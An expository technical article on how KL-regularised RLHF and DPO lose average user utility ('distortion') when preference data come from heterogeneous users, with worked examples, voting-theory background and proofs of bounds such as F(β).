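# Distortion of KL-regularised RLHF policies when preference data do not match the model or its users

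## How a model is fine-tuned on the choices of many different users

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to produce responses people prefer. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and from many such choices a developer estimates a reward, which is a number for each possible response. The developer then trains the model to produce responses with high reward while staying close to the original model. The method was designed with one typical user in mind, whose choices are a bit noisy but otherwise consistent. Because real users disagree with each other, a model trained this way can give them less benefit on average than another model that stays just as close to the original. Distortion is the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit users actually get.

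OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on demonstrations written by contractors, then asked contractors to rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. They trained a reward model on all the pairs in those rankings, then trained the language model against the reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their disagreements reflect both carelessness and real differences in taste, and the pipeline treats both as noise. The basic method has not changed much since. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents a reward model followed by training with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

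*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models the pipeline with each user having their own preferences, to study what happens when the differences in taste are real. The account below follows that set-up for one prompt and a finite list of possible responses.

### Users and their choices

A user is modelled as a list of utilities, with one number u(x) between 0 and 1 for each response x. The user population D is a probability distribution over these lists. A policy π is a probability distribution over responses, which is what a language model defines for a fixed prompt. The average utility of a policy is the expected utility of a response drawn from π to a user drawn from D.

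Nobody observes utilities directly. The developer sees only choices. Two responses x and y come independently from a comparison distribution μ, which gives every response at least some chance of appearing. A user drawn from D then picks x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the logistic function. If the user likes both responses equally, the choice is a coin flip. The parameter β, the choice sharpness, sets how reliably a difference in utility shows up in the choice. At β = 1 a user still picks a worthless response over a perfect one 27% of the time; at β = 4.6 this happens 1% of the time. (The papers call β a temperature, which is confusing, because a higher β makes choices less random.)

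Each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that user's own utilities. The developer does not see who made each choice, so can learn only the share of the population that would pick x over y. This share, p(x ≻ y), is the average of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) over D.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that an average of Bradley-Terry models is in general not a Bradley-Terry model. In an example with β = 4 and three responses a, b and c, half the users assign the responses utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Across the population, a beats b 69% of the time, and b beats c equally often. A single Bradley-Terry user with those two win rates would pick a over c 83% of the time. The actual share is 74%, because the indifferent users pick a over c only half the time, however far apart the other users'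 utilities are. No single set of rewards can therefore match all three win rates.

### One reward for everyone

RLHF fits a single list of rewards anyway. The developer looks for the reward r that makes the observed choices most likely, on the assumption that one Bradley-Terry user made them all. In practice this means maximising

the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

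The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. If all users shared the same utilities, this procedure would recover βu(x) up to an additive constant, given enough data.

With mixed users there is no true r to recover, and the fit becomes a compromise between pairs it cannot match all at once. Setting the derivative to zero shows what kind of compromise. With unlimited data, the fitted reward satisfies, for every response x,

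Σ_y μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y μ(y) p(x ≻ y).

The right side is the share of comparisons involving x that x wins, known as its Borda score. The left side is the share that the fitted reward predicts. The fit therefore gets each response's overall win rate right but may get individual pairs wrong. Because μ appears on both sides, pairs that are compared often count for more.

This makes the learned ranking depend on which responses the developer showed people. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type assigns the responses values of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4 (values are not confined to the range from 0 to 1). The second response has the highest average value, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. The first two responses appear equally often in the comparisons. If the third makes up 2% of the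 responses shown, the learned ranking correctly places the second above the first, but if it makes up 4%, their order is reversed. More data would not help, since the example already assumes an infinite amount.

The fit can also go wrong where μ plays no part. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two responses, rescaled here so that utilities run from 0 to 1. Let β = 10. Seven users in ten get utility 0.1 from response a and 0 from b. The other three get 0 from a and 1 from b. The average utility of b is 0.30 and that of a is 0.07. But the seven pick a with probability 0.73 and the three almost never do, so a wins 51% of the comparisons and ends up with the higher reward. This happens because each choice counts as at most one vote, however much the user cares. Aouad and colleagues derive the effect for utilities that are linear in some features of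 the response, when the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of the users' utilities, with the largest weights on the users who are least sure of their choices.

### The KL budget

Once there is a reward, the developer trains the model to earn it. If the reward were the only consideration, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and any error in the reward would have its full effect. So the developer keeps the new policy near a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood just before this stage. The usual measure of nearness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

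KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_x π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

The divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is zero when the policies π and π_ref are identical and positive otherwise. The developer sets a KL budget τ, the largest divergence allowed, and RLHF maximises expected reward over the policies with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ.

How far a KL budget lets the policy move depends heavily on where the reference policy already puts its probability. Suppose there are two responses and the reference policy produces each half the time. Moving all the probability to one of them gives a KL divergence of 1 · log(1/0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69, while an 80/20 split gives only 0.19. A budget of log 2 therefore allows any split between the two. If the reference policy instead produces one of the responses only 1% of the time, moving all the probability to that response gives a divergence of log 100, about 4.6, and a budget of log 2 raises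 its probability only to about 28%. No finite budget allows the policy to produce a response that the reference policy never produces.

### Why a penalty and a budget come to the same thing

Developers rarely set a budget. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead, and maximise

(expected reward under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ > 0 is the price of divergence. For a language model they usually charge it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. The charges for a response x add up to λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), and the average of this over the policy's own responses is λ times the KL divergence.

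The penalised problem has an exact solution. Write

π_λ(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ)/Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π_λ. So the solution takes the reference policy and multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. As λ falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out.

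Penalising divergence with weight λ gives the same policies as limiting it with a budget. Let τ be the divergence of the penalised solution π_λ. Any other policy within that budget has a penalty no larger than that of π_λ. If it also had a higher reward, it would beat π_λ on the penalised objective, which is impossible. Hence π_λ is also the best policy for budget τ. Conversely, each budget corresponds to some λ. When λ is huge, the policy stays at π_ref and the divergence is zero. As λ falls, the divergence rises continuously until it equals the budget. If the budget is so large that the policy can put all its probability on the top-scoring responses, the budget no longer binds and λ is zero. Gölz and colleagues prove the equivalence formally.

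In the two-response example, with a 50/50 reference and a reward gap of 1, a penalty of λ = 1 gives the better-scoring response 73% of the probability and corresponds to a budget of 0.11. A penalty of λ = 0.25 gives it 98% and corresponds to a budget of 0.60.

However, the λ that corresponds to a given τ depends on the reward. If every reward doubles, the same λ allows a larger divergence. Fitted rewards tend to grow with β, so a developer who keeps λ fixed while users' choices become sharper is in effect raising the budget τ. This is one reason to state results in terms of τ, which allows a fair comparison between methods with the same budget.

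### Why DPO gives the same policy

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. DPO adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. For each comparison in which someone chose x over y, the loss is

−log σ(λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))).

Rafailov and colleagues write β for the constant here called λ. It has nothing to do with the sharpness of anyone's choices.

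Let r̂(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)). The loss becomes −log σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)), which is the loss that RLHF minimises when it fits a reward. Minimising it over policies is equivalent to minimising it over rewards, because for any reward r, the policy π_λ from the closed form above has r̂(x) = r(x) − λ log Z. The term λ log Z is the same for every response, so it cancels in r̂(x) − r̂(y). The best policy for DPO is therefore the one whose r̂ matches the fitted reward up to a constant, which is the policy RLHF reaches with penalty λ.

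Rafailov and colleagues derived this for a population with a single underlying reward. Nothing in the change of variables depends on who made the choices, and Gölz and colleagues write out the argument for users who differ. Whatever average utility RLHF loses in this setting, then, DPO loses as well. (Nash learning from human feedback, which fits no reward, is a different matter.)

RLHF and DPO are equivalent only if the policy can represent any distribution and the reward can take any value on each response. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them when these conditions fail, assuming that users share one true reward. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If the policy class contains the optimal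 policy but the reward model cannot express the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. The methods can also perform differently when data are limited. If the true reward depends on only k of d features, DPO's error after n comparisons shrinks no faster than d/n, while the error of a reward model fitted to use few features can fall to roughly (k log d)/n. These differences disappear when there is a finite list of responses and each has its own free parameter, because both methods then minimise the same function of the same data.

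### Four distributions and two mismatches

The set-up so far contains three distributions, μ, π_ref and D. The theory assumes that the people who make the comparisons are a random sample of the people the model will serve, so D describes the utilities of both groups. In practice, the people who make the comparisons are often a separate group, whose utilities follow a fourth distribution, D′. InstructGPT is an example with all four distributions.

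| Distribution | What it describes | In InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| μ, comparison distribution | The responses that raters see | Outputs mostly from supervised models, some from models already trained with PPO |
| π_ref, reference policy | The model from which divergence is measured | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning |
| D, user population | The preferences of the people the model serves | OpenAI's customers and the users of their products |
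| D′, rater population | The preferences of the people who compare responses | About 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI |

Two of these are distributions over texts and two are distributions over people, and a mismatch can occur within either pair.

A response mismatch is a difference between μ, the distribution of responses that people compared, and π_ref, the distribution of responses that the starting model produces. In InstructGPT it was probably mild, since most of the comparisons came from supervised models. It can be much larger when a developer reuses a public dataset of comparisons between another model's outputs. When Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model that produced a dataset, they first trained a reference policy to imitate the preferred responses in it, to narrow the gap. Some theoretical work, such as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with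 Multiple Reference Models* (2025), assumes that the compared responses come from π_ref itself, so there is no mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the mismatch by a bound B on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If a response is thirty times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy's output, that logarithm is about 3.4.

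A response mismatch can be introduced deliberately to learn more about users' preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values. People who prefer such responses could not show it when choosing from the other sets. When the researchers prompted a model to write four responses representing diverse values at once, the share rose to 60%, and standard training methods became better at learning those preferences. The responses compared this way differ from the model's ordinary output. Zhang and colleagues did not measure average utility within a KL budget, so their experiments do not show whether the extra information is worth the mismatch.

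A rater mismatch is a difference between D′ and D that arises when the people who compared the responses have different preferences from the people who use the model. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that their contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, were "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models. The size of a rater mismatch is often hard to determine because, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes, public preference datasets rarely include detailed information about the raters.

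Either mismatch can occur without the other. A developer who samples every compared response from the reference policy and hires 40 contractors to judge them has no response mismatch, but may have a severe rater mismatch. A developer who uses a representative user panel's judgments of another company's model has no rater mismatch, but may have a severe response mismatch. The exact bounds of Gölz and colleagues and of Oko and colleagues concern response mismatch and assume that D′ equals D.

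### Simplifications

The analysis treats one prompt at a time. In practice users send many, and the prompts in the preference data may differ from those the model later receives. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies this shift separately. Treating each prompt alone also requires a policy class that can express any distribution over responses to each prompt, independently of the others. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so this is an idealisation, though a common one in the field.

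Unless stated otherwise, the number of comparisons is unlimited as well. Real datasets are far from this for any single prompt. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, and only one contractor judged most of the comparisons. In practice, the population's preferences on one prompt must be estimated from data on similar prompts, and the theory does not account for errors in that estimate. For the methods whose loss they bound from above, Gölz and colleagues also give a bound for finitely many users answering the same prompt. The extra error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of users, and it grows quickly if some responses are very rarely drawn from μ.

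## What distortion measures

We can show how to compute distortion with a variant of the earlier example, in which a majority with weak preferences narrowly outvotes a minority with more at stake. In this variant, all users choose between responses a and b with sharpness β = 4.6.

| Users | Share | Utility from a | Utility from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer a | 70% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Strongly prefer b | 30% | 0 | 1 |
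| Average | | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Response a again wins narrowly, with 50.3% of comparisons, and gets the higher reward. Suppose the reference policy produces each response half the time and the KL budget is log 2, which allows any mix of the two responses. RLHF then always produces a, which gives an average utility of 0.14, while the best policy always produces b, which gives 0.30. The distortion of RLHF on this instance is 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1.

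With a budget of 0.19, neither policy can go beyond an 80/20 split. RLHF gets 0.172, the best policy gets 0.268, and the ratio falls to 1.6. With a budget of zero, both policies equal the reference policy and the ratio is 1.

The distortion of a method, as opposed to an instance, is the worst such ratio. Let B_τ(π_ref) be the set of policies within KL divergence τ of the reference policy, and let AvgUtil_n(f) be the expected average utility of the policy that method f learns from n users. Gölz and colleagues define

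dist(f) = sup over D, π_ref and τ of limsup_{n→∞} [ max_{π ∈ B_τ(π_ref)} AvgUtil(π) / AvgUtil_n(f) ].

The supremum ranges over every population, reference policy and budget, while β and μ stay fixed. The limsup is taken as n grows without limit. A distortion of 3 means that users' average utility is at least a third of the best achievable, whatever the population. Each part of this formula is a choice, and some are debatable.

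### Why the number of users goes to infinity

Letting n grow removes every error that more data would fix. The remaining error differs from ordinary reward-model error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, for instance, splits a trained policy's error into parts due to sampling prompts and responses, applying the reward model to responses unlike its training data, and estimating a clipped KL penalty. None of these errors affects the table above. The fitted reward predicts the 50.3% win rate exactly, so testing it on fresh comparisons would reveal no error.

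A very different population would produce the same data. If all users were alike and valued a about 0.003 more than b, a would again win 50.3% of comparisons, but here a would be the right choice. A developer with one comparison per user cannot tell the two populations apart, however many users there are.

Distortion can also look like reward over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect reward raises the reward while the quality it stands for falls. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) describes how policy updates put weight on whatever scores highly under such a reward. In the table, as the budget grows, the expected reward rises while average utility drops from 0.22 at the reference policy to 0.172 and then 0.14. More comparisons can repair the reward when over-optimisation comes from gaps in the data, but here they would only confirm the same reward.

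### Why the benchmark has the same budget

The benchmark is the best policy within the KL budget, which separates the utility lost by choosing badly from the utility lost by staying close to the reference policy. Without this limit on the benchmark, even a method that knew everyone's utilities could score badly. As shown earlier, a budget of log 2 raises the probability of a response from 1% to only about 28%. If that response were the only useful one, such a method would have a distortion of 3.6, and a rarer response would give every method a worse score. Because the benchmark is limited to the budget, a distortion of 1 does not mean that users are happy, since the budget may have ruled out everything they like.

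It might seem fairer to set the benchmark's budget by the divergence the learned policy actually uses. Gölz and colleagues reject this, because a method that always returned π_ref would then score a perfect 1. Its divergence is zero, so its only competitor would be itself. With the budget fixed in advance, the same method can do terribly. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over m responses, of which one is worth 1 and the rest nothing, it delivers 1/m where a budget of log m would have allowed 1. (In the table, as it happens, doing nothing beats RLHF, with a ratio of 1.4 against 2.1.)

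A developer who uses a penalty instead of a budget learns the divergence only after training. An upper bound on distortion still applies because it holds for every budget. It guarantees a share of what was achievable at the final divergence, but the developer can't use it to tell whether a different penalty would have been better.

### Why a ratio, and what it costs

A ratio does not depend on the unit of utility, and it gives a guarantee that is easy to state. But it requires the utility scale to have a meaningful zero. If we replace each utility u in the table by (1 + u)/2 and double β, every utility is still between 0 and 1, every choice has the same probability as before, and RLHF learns the same policy. But the averages become 0.57 and 0.65, and the distortion drops from 2.1 to 1.1. Comparison data cannot determine which version is right, because choices depend only on differences in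 utility. With negative utilities, the ratio can become meaningless. For example, subtracting 0.14 from every original utility makes RLHF's average zero.

A distortion figure is meaningful only if a response with utility 0 is worthless to the user. The ratio is also the same whether utility falls from 0.02 to 0.01 or from 1 to 0.5, though the first fall might not matter to anyone.

Measuring the loss as a difference avoids the problem with the zero, because adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change differences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a bound of this kind for a policy that no other policy within the budget beats in pairwise preference. The loss is at most a multiple of the average gain users would get if each received their own favourite response instead of a draw from the best single policy, and the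 multiple depends only on β. In the table, giving everyone their favourite would yield 0.44, which is 0.14 above the best single policy. The multiple at β = 4.6 is 1.35, so the bound is 0.19, and the actual loss is 0.16. The bound is much more informative when users mostly agree, because the gain it multiplies is then small.

### Origins in voting theory

*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced distortion for software agents that assign an exact utility to each candidate but submit only a ranking. In this setting, distortion compares the total utility of the best candidate with that of the winner, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings.

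*Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) gives an example where the winner has a hundredth of the best candidate's total utility, and concludes that without further assumptions every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion. Theorists therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities sum to 1. Even then, the distortion of the best deterministic rule grows as m², where m is the number of candidates. Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, achieves this rate. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for this. Of n voters, at least n/m must rank the winner first, and each of them gets at least 1/m from their top candidate. The winner's total is at least n/m² and no candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². The Borda rule, which elects the candidate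 with the highest Borda score, has unbounded distortion even when each voter's utilities sum to 1.

Picking the winner partly at random reduces distortion, but only to a limited extent. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, divide the voters into √m equal groups, each with its own favourite candidate. Any rule must give at least one of these favourites a probability of winning of 1/√m or less. Suppose the group behind that favourite cares about no other candidate, while everyone outside the group gets 1/m from every candidate. The favourite then has a total utility of at least n/√m, and every other candidate has at most n/m. The distortion is therefore at least √m/3, which is 10 for 900 candidates. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found a rule that achieves the √m rate, and *Distortion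 in Online Voting* (2026) still gives √m and m² as the best possible rates with and without randomness. A language model has so many possible responses that these guarantees are too weak to be useful.

### What random choices reveal

All these constructions use voters who rank candidates they value almost equally. A ranking doesn't show how much the voter cares about the difference. If the users in the table always picked the response they preferred, response a would win 70% of comparisons whether the majority's utility from it were 0.2 or 0.001. At 0.001, the distortion would be over 400.

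Under the Bradley-Terry model, weak preferences produce choices close to 50/50. If the majority's utility from a drops to 0.1, a wins only 43% of comparisons, so RLHF picks b. The majority has to care enough for a to win, which limits how bad the mistake can be. Gölz and colleagues took inspiration from a simpler model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each voter names one candidate, with probability equal to their utility for that candidate. The vote counts are then unbiased estimates of total utility. Bradley-Terry choices understate strong preferences because the logistic curve flattens as utility differences grow. But the curve lies between two straight lines, which is enough to bound distortion in terms of β, with no dependence on m.

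The change reverses some classical results. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) shows that Borda now has bounded distortion for any number of candidates, as does Copeland, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. Plurality, the best rule in the classical setting, can have distortion that grows exponentially with β until the number of candidates limits it. The paper compares the noise to smoothed analysis, in which an adversary designs the worst case and random noise then makes it less severe.

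The benefit requires users' choices to be noisier when less is at stake. If users made errors at a fixed rate whatever the stakes, their choices would again carry no information about the intensity of their preferences, and the classical problem would return.

Another way to avoid the harsh bounds is to treat utilities as distances between voters and candidates. The best deterministic rule then has a distortion of 3. But this is a strong assumption to make about responses to a prompt, because distances obey the triangle inequality. As Gölz and colleagues point out, this implies that if one user likes both x and y, and another likes x, the second must like y too.

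### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case ratio may be a poor guide to what usually happens. Boutilier and colleagues tested the Borda rule on 1,000 randomly generated electorates at each of several sizes. The average loss was under 1% at every size, and no electorate lost more than 10%. They also used ratings of eight jokes by some 50,000 people, divided into groups of 100. Borda again lost less than 1% on average and about 10% at worst. The tests were easier than RLHF in two respects, since the voters gave complete rankings and there was no reference policy to stay near.

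Brodkey and colleagues come closer to the RLHF setting. They took ratings of four coffees from about 3,000 people and simulated one comparison per person, in which each person picked the coffee they had rated higher. This is the limit of infinite β, where the worst-case bound is infinite. Even in the group that fared worst, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) had an average distortion of only 1.28. The same figure was 1.36 for six answers to why the sky is blue, rated by a language model playing different personas. But the budget was only 0.5, which keeps any policy fairly near the reference and limits how much it can lose. On the coffees, the untrained reference policy did better than NLHF, scoring 1.12 by the same measure.

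An average-case analysis requires a probability distribution over populations, and nobody knows the right one. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) uses impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely. Boutilier and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, though they use it for some of their own results. A worst-case bound holds for any population, but it may be determined by populations that do not exist.

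A middle course is to take the worst case only over utilities that fit the votes actually cast. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find the best randomised rule in this sense, and *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) studies how to compute such distortion values exactly. For a developer with real comparison data, this measure would be more useful than a bound over all conceivable users.

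### Is average utility the right goal?

Reducing distortion is only worthwhile if people have numerical utilities, those utilities can be compared between people, and a higher average utility is better. Boutilier and colleagues state these assumptions for voting and concede that none of them holds in every setting.

Developers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but those numbers still have meaning. Expected utility theory derives them from a person's choices between gambles. In the Bradley-Terry model, a single user who judged the same pairs many times would reveal every difference in their utilities if β were known.

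Comparing utilities between people is harder, and expected utility theory offers no satisfactory way to do it. The RLHF model does it by giving everyone the same β, so two users who pick a over b equally often count as having equally much at stake, even though one may simply be more decisive. Boutilier and colleagues reply that utilities are at least roughly comparable in areas such as e-commerce, where researchers already routinely maximise total utility. Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 also stops any single user from dominating the average, though a nearly indifferent user can count for very little. Requiring each user's utilities to sum to 1 would give everyone the same total to distribute. Which of these rules is fairer is a moral question that comparison data cannot settle.

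Aouad and colleagues appeal to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to justify using the average. If individuals and society all follow expected utility theory, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, so equal weights are a further assumption.

In the table, the policy with the highest average utility always produces b, which gives 70% of users nothing. Maximising the utility of the worst-off users means producing b one time in six, which gives both groups 0.17 and has a distortion of 1.8. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, means producing b 30% of the time, with a distortion of 1.6. Each of these two policies is right by its own standard. Gölz and colleagues call a high average necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population,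 though an egalitarian could dispute that it is necessary.

In practice the two goals conflict less than this suggests. Ebadian and colleagues observe that a rule which neglects the favourites of a large group risks a big loss in total utility, because that group may be the one that cares about the outcome. Their rule with the lowest possible distortion works by choosing a representative set of candidates. They also show that the best distortion achievable from rankings grows only as log m when measured by Nash welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the aggregate loss arises across individual participants and groups.

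Part of the conflict also comes from giving everyone the same policy. If the model could tell the two kinds of user apart and serve each their favourite, the average would be 0.44 and the distortion would be 0.30/0.44, or 0.68. The ratio can fall below 1 because the benchmark is the best single policy, and a policy that adapts to its users can beat it. Brodkey and colleagues give a similar example.

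## The loss that remains when nothing is mismatched

A developer could in principle avoid both mismatches by asking a random sample of the users to compare responses drawn from the reference policy. Even if the developer also sets a KL budget large enough to allow any policy and collects unlimited comparisons, users can still end up with less than half the average utility that the best policy would give them. Some of this loss comes from the way RLHF uses the comparisons. No method that gets one comparison per user can avoid the rest, because populations with different best responses can produce identical data.

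### From win rates to average utilities

If the logistic curve were a straight line, a response's margin of victory would be proportional to its lead in average utility, so the comparisons would reveal the best response. Gölz and colleagues bound the error from the curvature by placing the curve between two straight lines.

Let t = β(u(x) − u(y)), which lies between −β and β. When t is positive, σ(t) − 1/2 rises from zero ever more slowly. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4, and above the chord that joins its values at 0 and β, which has slope

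ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

At β = 5 the chord's slope is 0.099, about two fifths of the tangent's. When t is negative the positions reverse, so the curve lies above the tangent and below the chord.

Write U(x) for the average of u(x) over all users. The linearisation lemma is that, for any two responses x and y,

β(ℓU(x) − U(y)/4) ≤ p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)).

The proof of the upper bound starts with a single user. If the user prefers x, the tangent gives σ(t) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)). Replacing the 1/4 in front of u(y) with the smaller number ℓ does not decrease the right side, because u(y) is never negative. If the user prefers y, the chord gives σ(t) − 1/2 ≤ βℓ(u(x) − u(y)), and replacing the ℓ in front of u(x) with 1/4 does not decrease the right side either, because u(x) is never negative. In both cases, the user's probability of picking x exceeds 1/2 by at most β(u(x)/4 − ℓu(y)).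 This expression is linear in the utilities, so averaging over users replaces each u with U. The lower bound follows by swapping x and y, since p(x ≻ y) = 1 − p(y ≻ x).

Now suppose that x wins at least half of its comparisons with y. Then the upper bound cannot be negative, so U(x)/4 ≥ ℓU(y), and U(y) is at most (1/4)/ℓ times U(x). This ratio of the two slopes is

F(β) = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

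The winner of a head-to-head contest therefore gives users at least 1/F(β) of the average utility the loser would. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 4.6, the loser's average utility was 2.1 times the winner's, which is below the bound of F(4.6) = 2.35. With only two responses and no binding budget, RLHF always picks the winner, so its distortion never exceeds F(β).

For small β, F(β) is close to 1 + β²/12, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over a short range. For large β, it is close to β/2. Noisy choices are therefore more informative about average utility than sharp ones, but only because the comparisons are unlimited. When β is low, every win rate is close to one half and takes many comparisons to measure. If two responses differ by 0.1 in average utility, the better one wins about 52.5% of the time at β = 1 and about 50.25% at β = 0.1. The developer needs around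 400 comparisons at β = 1 and 40,000 at β = 0.1 just to bring the sampling error down to the size of the better response's lead over 50%.

### A loss that no method can avoid

The lemma leaves open whether another method could do better than F(β). Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can when each user provides only one comparison. They construct a population in which the two responses in every comparison are equally likely to win. In one example, β = 5 and there are a large number m of possible responses, one of which, a, is special.

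| Users | Share | Utility from a | Utility from each other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love a | 2.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefer the others | 97.5% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.0247 | 0.0098 |

Response a is 2.53 times as good as any other. The minority picks it over another response 99.3% of the time and the majority 48.75% of the time, which comes to exactly 50% overall. Every user values the other responses equally, so comparisons between them are also 50/50.

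The two groups cancel out because the logistic curve is steepest near zero. A minority user has one unit of utility at stake and raises a's chance of winning to 0.493 above one half. A majority user has only 0.01 at stake and lowers the chance to 0.0125 below one half, which is 1.25 per unit of utility. Each unit of the majority's utility therefore affects the win rate 2.53 times as much as a unit of the minority's.

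If some other response were the special one, the developer would see the same coin flips. Any method chooses at least one response with probability 1/m or less. If that response is the special one, the users get almost nothing from it, and their average utility is only slightly above 0.0098. With 100 responses, the distortion is therefore at least 2.50. With more responses and a majority that cares even less, this bound approaches F(5) = 2.534.

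The same construction works for any β. If the majority gets utility ε from each ordinary response, every comparison is a coin flip when the minority and majority are in the ratio σ(βε) − 1/2 to σ(β) − 1/2. (The appendix of the paper misprints the majority's share, giving it the minority's numerator. The calculation that follows uses the right one.) The special response is then better than the others by a factor of

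(σ(βε) − 1/2)/(ε(σ(β) − 1/2)).

As ε shrinks, the numerator approaches βε/4, the value on the tangent, and the whole expression approaches F(β). So the lemma's two slopes also determine the worst case. No method can guarantee a distortion below F(β) from one comparison per user. Nash learning, covered in a later section, achieves exactly F(β).

Brodkey and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every sample size, even if the developer chooses each pair in light of all previous answers, because every possible pair yields a coin flip. In their version, the reference policy gives every response the same probability and the budget is log m, which allows any policy, so the loss does not depend on any mismatch.

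The same construction works with utilities larger than 0.01 and 0.025, where the difference matters more. With β still at 5, suppose 39% of users get a utility of 1 from response a and nothing from the others, while the other 61% get 0.3 from every response except a. All comparisons are again 50/50, but response a now has an average utility of 0.39 and the others 0.18. The ratio is 2.15, and the loss is 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

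The number of responses matters more. With only two, a developer who saw a tie could choose between them at random. In the example with the 2.5% minority, users would then get the average of 0.0247 and 0.0098, for a distortion of 1.43. The full loss requires many mediocre responses that the majority slightly prefers to a single excellent one. This is plausible for a language model, since most prompts have many acceptable answers. The loss doesn't depend on exact ties either. If the majority cared a little more, response a would lose narrowly to every other response, and a developer who trusted the win rates would confidently choose a different one.

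### Why RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score

The fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. This follows from the best-fit condition given earlier, under which each response's predicted overall win rate equals its Borda score. Gölz and colleagues credit this observation to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023).

Let G(t) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(t − r(y)). The predicted win rate of x is G(r(x)), where G is the same function for every x and is strictly increasing because σ is. So r(x) > r(z) exactly when x has a higher Borda score than z.

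Without a binding budget, RLHF therefore always produces the Borda winner. Only the order of the rewards matters here, not their size. That order still depends on μ, so a response can win by doing well against common opponents even if it loses to a better one that is rarely shown.

### How much RLHF can lose without a binding budget

Two uses of the lemma show that RLHF's distortion is at most F(β)². Let w be the Borda winner, let x\* be the response with the highest average utility, and let U(μ) be the average utility of a response drawn from μ. Write BC for the Borda score. Averaging the lemma over opponents y drawn from μ gives

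BC(w) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(w)/4 − ℓU(μ)),

BC(x\*) − 1/2 ≥ β(ℓU(x\*) − U(μ)/4).

Each comparison has one winner, so the average Borda score of a response drawn from μ is 1/2, and the Borda winner w scores at least that. The bound on BC(w) then implies that U(μ) ≤ F(β)U(w), so the average utility of responses drawn from μ is at most F(β) times the utility of the Borda winner.

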